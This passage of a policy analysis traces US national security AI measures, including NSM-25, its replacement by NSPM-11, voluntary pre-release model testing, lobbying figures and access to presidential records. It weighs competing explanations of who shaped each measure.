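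These provisions also covered two kinds of safety, which officials tended to discuss together. The framework addressed how the government's own use of AI might harm people, while Section 3.3 mostly addressed harm that criminals, foreign states or the models themselves might cause. An agency's full compliance with the framework would not prevent a company from releasing a model that helped someone make a weapon.

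### Reactions in 2024 and early 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) highlighted AISI's formal authorisation as the main federal contact for AI companies. This was a gain for safety groups because it gave AISI a place in national security policy as well as in a measurement laboratory. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Commerce Department for much more the same month, in their comments on the reporting rule.

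Security analysts mostly approved of the memorandum. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the push to use AI in both defence and attack in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* observed that the government now regarded AI companies as a strategic asset to protect, and knew far more than they did about foreign spies and terrorists. CSIS thought the White House had identified the right obstacles to adoption, such as hiring and purchasing rules, but warned that agencies had struggled with them for years.

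Civil liberties experts focused on enforcement. Just Security pointed out that the memorandum required several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress, so the executive branch would oversee itself. This was the most serious criticism of the framework, because the framework left so much to each agency's chief AI officer. Experts writing for DFRLab also thought the term "national security systems" was too broad for agencies to apply consistently, and doubted that the planned training would stop staff from trusting AI too much. Many of them still appreciated the risk management rules.

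On the press call, a journalist from Defense One cited researchers at the AI Now Institute, who had warned that commercial models produce false information and may have been trained on Americans' private data. An official answered that agencies would have to approve each system for its purpose and would begin with pilots. Another reporter asked whether the United States would consider banning lethal autonomous weapons. The officials did not answer the question and pointed instead to the framework, the Pentagon directive and an international declaration.

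In a Lawfare discussion recorded about 12 days before the presidential election, Kevin Frazier asked why the memorandum mattered if a new administration might soon take over.

### Rescission and NSPM-11

In January 2025, Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day. He revoked the 2023 order that day but left the memorandum in place. This was legally odd because NSM-25 took many of its definitions from that order. Trump's review of actions taken under the order presumably covered the memorandum, yet it remained in place for more than 16 months. During that time, CAISI kept AISI's role as the main contact for testing, much as section 3.3 had described it.

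On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that this came three days after the executive order that set up voluntary cyber testing of frontier models. NSPM-11 also rescinds the "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the companion framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

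NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two are about quickly getting the best commercial models from several suppliers to soldiers and intelligence officers. The third requires systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The fourth makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting the law and civil liberties.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
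|---|---|---|
| Tests of commercial models before public release | AISI leads voluntary tests | No provision |
| Main purpose of testing | Finding out whether models could help with attacks or act dangerously, as well as whether government systems work | Making sure that systems the government uses are secure and work as intended |
| Who develops the tests | AISI, with the NSA and the Energy Department for classified work | The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
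| Forbidden uses | A list of nine, including removing the human from nuclear decisions | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; no detailed list |
| Safeguards for risky uses | Risk assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation and monitoring | A governance policy for officials to write within 90 days |
| Suppliers' control over their models | No provision | Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a system without approval |

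The loss of pre-release testing was smaller in practice than on paper, because CAISI still had its agreements with five developers and the executive order of 2 June covered advanced cyber capabilities. But NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI, so the centre lost the presidential charter its predecessor received in 2024. Its work on biological weapons, and on models that act or build other models by themselves, now depended more on the Commerce Secretary and the companies.

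NSPM-11 gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with willing developers to help them with security. These could include shared intelligence, checks on staff and joint red-team exercises. The aim was to stop foreigners from stealing or copying American models, a risk that NSM-25 also addressed.

Under a new rule in NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, a point that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) told contractors to note. Trump probably had in mind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that February. An agency can keep an offending supplier for up to a year by granting an exception and reporting it to the White House. Biden's framework had used one-year waivers to excuse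 agencies from safeguards.

Rescinding the framework also removed its explicit public ban on taking humans out of nuclear decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equally specific replacement, though it requires adherence to the chain of command and has its own classified annex. Other rules may still require a human in these decisions.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. That exaggerates the caution of 2024, when Sullivan was telling officers to adopt AI quickly. Both presidents wanted rapid adoption but differed over how many written limits should come with it. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* was harsher, saying that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies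 little idea of how to protect them. The comparison in the table supports EPIC on the second point, at least until officials write the new policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually favours stronger AI rules, was more welcoming. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* highlighted the plans for more technical experts and an updated directive on autonomous weapons. Trump also told the federal personnel office to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help agencies with national security problems when needed.

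Buchanan predicted in December 2024 that there would be "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump. The prediction was about right for chips, energy, adoption and even voluntary testing, but wrong for the framework. The new governance policy was due by 3 September 2026 and the standard testing methods by 3 October, though the methods were to be published only "where appropriate".

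## Four explanations of the form the measures took

Four explanations could account for the reporting rule, the testing agreements and NSM-25 taking the form they did:

- Outside advisers and their funders supplied the content.
- Officials pursued their own security aims and chose advisers who agreed with them.
- AI companies secured light or voluntary terms.
- Agencies carried out what the 2023 order had already told them to do.

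More than one of these explanations can be true of the same measure. An official might want a reporting rule, ask an adviser to draft it, and then remove the parts the companies would oppose.

### How political scientists judge influence

The simplest method is to compare what a group asked for with what the government did. This works best for agency rules, because groups file public comments on a proposal and researchers can check the final text for the changes they wanted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, which has produced conflicting results. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. Computer analyses of very large sets of comments have found weak links at best between requests and final rules.

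An agency can also cite a comment without acting on it. One study in the review covered 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between request and result does not prove influence either, since the agency may have wanted the same thing anyway.

Specific requests that reappear in policy are better evidence of influence than general ones. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown student paper, Dinesh compared seven companies' written requests with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Six companies wanted faster permits for data centres and the plan promised them, but an administration keen on data centres would presumably have done that unprompted. Meta had asked for a nationwide data centre permit under a specific section of the Clean Water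 Act, and the plan proposed exploring that permit. Dinesh rules out coincidence partly because the law requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies to rules, and the plan was not a rule. Agencies can also consider a request without granting it.

Process tracing follows a decision through its drafts, meetings and messages. Some evidence is necessary for an explanation to hold but does not prove it. For example, if RAND had sent its first draft after officials finished section 4.2 of the 2023 order, RAND could not have supplied the idea. An earlier draft would not prove that RAND supplied it, because officials might have requested the draft with the idea already in mind. An email in which an official asked RAND what companies should have to report would come much closer to proof.

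Researchers can also ask what would have happened in 2023 without RAND by looking for a similar case in which the suspected influence was missing. The European Union adopted a compute threshold too, but it had some of the same advisers, so it is not a clean comparison. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, the code of practice for Europe's AI rules drew on the work of GovAI researchers. The change of president in 2025 is a better test, since it removed most of the senior officials and the 2023 order at once.

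The usual comparison of public comments with a final rule is impossible here because BIS never finished its rule, and neither the agreements nor NSM-25 went out for comment.

### Advisers and their funders

Officials writing AI policy in 2023 needed technical ideas quickly, and one network had them ready. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* contains the fullest version of this argument. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the effective altruists, said that groups such as Open Philanthropy had begun building a policy network on AI's existential risks nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said that technologists who disagreed had no funding or organisations to help them make their case. If so, the advisers could influence a rule just by being available when officials asked what it should contain, without having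 to win an argument.

If this explanation is right, the measures should contain ideas that were unusual outside the network, and advisers' drafts should predate officials' own. Politico listed the policies the network and its allies favoured: reporting rules for advanced models, licences for AI companies, restrictions on open models, limits on combining AI with biotechnology, and a pause. The 2024 measures included reporting rules and some steps on biology, but no licences, open-model restrictions or pause.

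Access did not guarantee agreement either. In November 2023 Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu in person to restrict open models. Lieu was noncommittal and told Politico he was unsure whether AI posed such large-scale threats.

The critics Politico quoted had some reason to overstate the network's power. Several were rivals for officials' attention, and some spoke anonymously because they feared losing funding. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had an incentive to understate that power. He replied that a broad set of experts, including people building the technology, now recognised the risks his foundation emphasised. If Berger was right, officials could have heard about those risks from many people the foundation did not pay.

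#### Safety organisations' claims of credit

GovAI's annual report makes fairly modest claims. Besides the European code, it lists AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks and an international report on AI risks as work that drew on its researchers, and it mentions former fellows who took policy and governance jobs. None of these examples is an American government measure. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes op-eds, press commentary, talks and podcasts alongside policy work, and much of this is public rather than quiet advocacy. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the centre's job as giving decision-makers data-driven analysis, which is a claim that the analysis is useful, not that it changed a decision.

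Donors read annual reports, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate in them. But after Politico's articles and Ted Cruz's letters, an American group that boasted of writing federal policy would have invited more scrutiny. RAND's statements changed as these incentives would suggest. Jason Matheny, its chief executive, claimed influence when speaking to staff in 2023, when he had reason to make them feel that their work mattered. Once RAND was under attack and had reason to look like a neutral adviser, a spokesperson played down Matheny's part.

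Jason Green-Lowe had the clearest reason to overstate. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. In a 2025 appeal, he called its work "extremely important" and said it had 30 days to find money or close. The center closed, and *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a retrospective from that September, admits to hiring mistakes but also blames funders for favouring research over advocacy.

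The centre's position implies that quiet advocacy can achieve only what an administration is willing to do by itself, and that the next administration can undo it. The fate of the reporting rule and NSM-25 mostly supports this. However, openly lobbying Congress did not produce a federal law on frontier models either. The 10^26 threshold also survives in California and New York statutes. Legislators in those states could have found the number in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but its use in a presidential order presumably made it easier to adopt.

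### Officials' own aims

Some officials had formed their views on AI and security well before 2023, as Ben Buchanan had on computing power. They may therefore have turned to RAND because it employed former colleagues who shared those views. If so, Open Philanthropy was funding help with a policy that officials already wanted.

If this explanation is right, the measures should extend earlier security policy, and officials should take only the parts of an adviser's proposal that serve that policy. The 2023 order's selective use of Jeff Alstott's recommendations seems to roughly fit this pattern, though the limits of the Defense Production Act could also explain what officials left out.

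The larger difficulty is deciding who counts as an outsider, since Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan all moved between outside organisations and the White House. The cluster requirement, for example, would be an official's idea if Alstott first thought of it before leaving government, but an adviser's if he thought of it at RAND.

Officials' accounts also call for some skepticism. Buchanan was in a position to know who wrote the measures, but critics accuse him of serving a funder, which gives him good reason to stress his independence.

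### Companies and light terms

The large AI developers did not need to defeat regulation if they could influence its content. Their voluntary commitments of July 2023 gave the government a programme that would require little of them. This explanation predicts measures that follow the companies' existing practice and give nobody the power to stop a release. All three measures fit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials who wanted that power and had no statute to provide it would also have written measures that fit.

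#### The interview study

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about how companies were trying to shape American AI policy. The interviews were anonymous, took place online in January and February 2024, and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found the experts through expert lists, web searches and referrals. Two had worked for Congress, five worked in academia or research, six in American civil society, and four in European or British think tanks. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

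The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. The commonest answers were:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
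| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said that barriers to entry did not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". These answers count against Cruz's theory that the big developers wanted rules to hold back smaller rivals.

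The study's best support for the company explanation concerns the voluntary commitments of July 2023. An executive at an American think tank worried that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Biden's order turned several of those promises into reporting requirements. Another interviewee, from a European think tank, said the very early stage of lawmaking may matter most because it determines what a draft looks like. The same would apply to an executive order.

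The interviews took place before all three measures, and nobody in the sample worked for the White House or a federal agency. The counts depend partly on the list the interviewer supplied, and they record which tactics experts noticed, not which worked. RAND's donors paid for the study, and its lead author was a RAND fellow. The study examined only companies' influence, so it could not test the charge that a foundation had gained influence through RAND.

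*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and much less cautious, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. But Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. In 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Their finding does not rule out influence in private meetings.

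#### Lobbying in 2024

OpenAI raised its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic raised its spending from $280,000 to $720,000, according to Tech Edition (2025). Together with Cohere, another developer, their total rose from $610,000 to $2.71 million. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) called that total tiny compared with the $61.5 million that the larger technology industry spent. Anthropic also hired its first in-house lobbyist.

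Open Philanthropy's technology grants to RAND in 2023 totaled $16 million, nearly six times what the three developers spent on lobbying the following year. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the grants also paid for training and research, and lobbying totals leave out most of what a company spends on policy research. Still, it would be hard to argue that the newer AI companies outspent the safety network.

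In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists rather than spending. They found that 3,101 lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2024, or 24% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. They wrote for Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation and has a reason to emphasise corporate power. They counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once in a year, so most of these lobbyists probably never discussed frontier models. They also note that keyword searches miss lobbying described in other terms.

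Dinesh found that in 2024 OpenAI reported lobbying on nine bills and Anthropic on four, all of them about AI, while Microsoft reported lobbying on 30 AI bills. This lobbying concerned Congress, which did not write the 2024 measures. None of these figures separately measures pressure on BIS, AISI or the National Security Council. A chief executive who meets officials a few times a year does not normally have to register as a lobbyist.

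Spending more on lobbying does not guarantee better treatment, either. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, well over twice its total for 2024. That quarter, the government forced it to withdraw two models.

### Instructions from the 2023 order

Biden's earlier order may explain the 2024 measures without any new influence. It had already called for company reports, work on testing and a national security memorandum, and civil servants with deadlines then carried it out. If this explanation is right, each measure should match the order closely and appear near its due date. BIS sent out its first survey two days before the deadline, which fits the expected timing.

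For the reporting rule, though, this explanation mostly shifts the question to why the previous year's order said what it did. RAND's drafts, officials' aims and companies' promises could all have influenced the order. The explanation also cannot account for anything in the 2024 measures that the order did not require.

### The three measures compared

| Explanation | Reporting rule | Testing agreements | NSM-25 |
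|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers supplied the content | Strong for the 2023 text behind the rule, which RAND staff helped draft; no evidence for BIS's later changes | Weak: the companies had endorsed government testing at Bletchley | Limited: two of AISI's four test subjects reflect long-standing concerns of AI safety researchers, but nobody has produced an outside draft |
| Officials pursued their own aims | Good: BIS tied the reports to defence, and Biden's officials had already treated computing power as a security matter | Good: AISI needed access it could not compel | Strong: White House officials wrote it and gave some of the tasks to themselves |
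| Companies secured light terms | Mixed: no power to block a model, but more reports than the trade bodies wanted | Strong: voluntary, unpublished and with no announced penalties | Mixed: no duties for companies, and faster permits after their chief executives asked for power |
| Agencies carried out the order | Strong: the duty, the threshold and most of the questions came from it | Weak: the order did not call for agreements | Mixed: the order required a memorandum but did not mention government tests of commercial models |

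For the reporting rule, the explanations based on advisers and on the order are compatible. Once Biden had signed text that RAND staff helped to write, BIS carried it forward, and RAND did not need to persuade anyone in 2024. BIS also made some changes of its own, such as redefining a cluster. None of these were in Alstott's public recommendations, and they look like a technical agency's refinements to a definition. The trade bodies wanted fewer reports, but BIS never granted or refused their requests. The rule lapsed because Trump won the election, which none of the four explanations would have predicted.

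The agreements suited both officials and companies, so there is little point in choosing between those two explanations. The change of president helps to rule out the others. Agreements that depended on Biden's instructions or his advisers should have ended with them, but both agreements outlasted the 2023 order and the institute's first leaders. However, continuing a testing programme is easier than starting one, so the programme's survival is better evidence of why it lasted than of who first proposed it.

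The 2023 order called for NSM-25, but the officials who drafted it had considerable freedom over its contents. The instructions to test whether models could act maliciously by themselves, or build other dangerous models, are the part most likely to have come from AI safety researchers. By 2024, however, AISI employed such researchers, including Paul Christiano, and officials could have got the ideas from them without consulting anyone outside government.

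The companies' request for electricity is the clearest example in NSM-25 of a request that was granted. But officials already thought the country needed more power stations to stay ahead, so the companies may only have shown them which permits to speed up. Trump's replacement for NSM-25 kept the emphasis on rapid adoption but dropped the detailed list of forbidden uses. That suggests the list depended heavily on Biden's officials, while many people in both administrations and in the companies wanted faster adoption.

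### The records that remain closed

The White House's drafts and messages would allow much better process tracing, but the public can't request them under the Freedom of Information Act until 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the library may release some earlier. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made such papers public property, and the National Archives has held Biden's since he left office. They should include the National Security Council's files on NSM-25 and much of the White House correspondence about the 2023 order.

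The most useful papers may take longer to become public. Before leaving office, a president can restrict six categories of record for up to 12 years, including properly classified national security information and confidential advice, according to American Oversight's *Records from Trump's First Term Are Eligible for Public Release*. For Biden's papers, 12 years would end in January 2037. Researchers would want to see the advice, so it could matter a great deal whether archivists treat a RAND draft as confidential advice or as ordinary correspondence. Requests also move slowly. An archives official told CBS News that a backlog of thousands builds up almost as soon as the five years end.

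In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional. Judge John Bates ruled against the administration and ordered White House staff, including the National Security Council, to comply with the act from 26 May, CBS News reported. Judges heard the administration's appeal on 16 October, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). They pressed its lawyer to say where a president's power over his work documents would end (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). The dispute is about Trump's papers, but without the act the public would also lose its clearest right to see Biden's.

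Anyone can request records from BIS and NIST now, without the five-year wait. The Washington Examiner obtained the papers on Buchanan's secondment this way. But agencies can withhold internal deliberations and companies' confidential information, and NIST has already declined to share its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. As private organisations, RAND and the AI companies do not have to answer such requests, so their own records will stay private unless they publish them or Congress subpoenas them.
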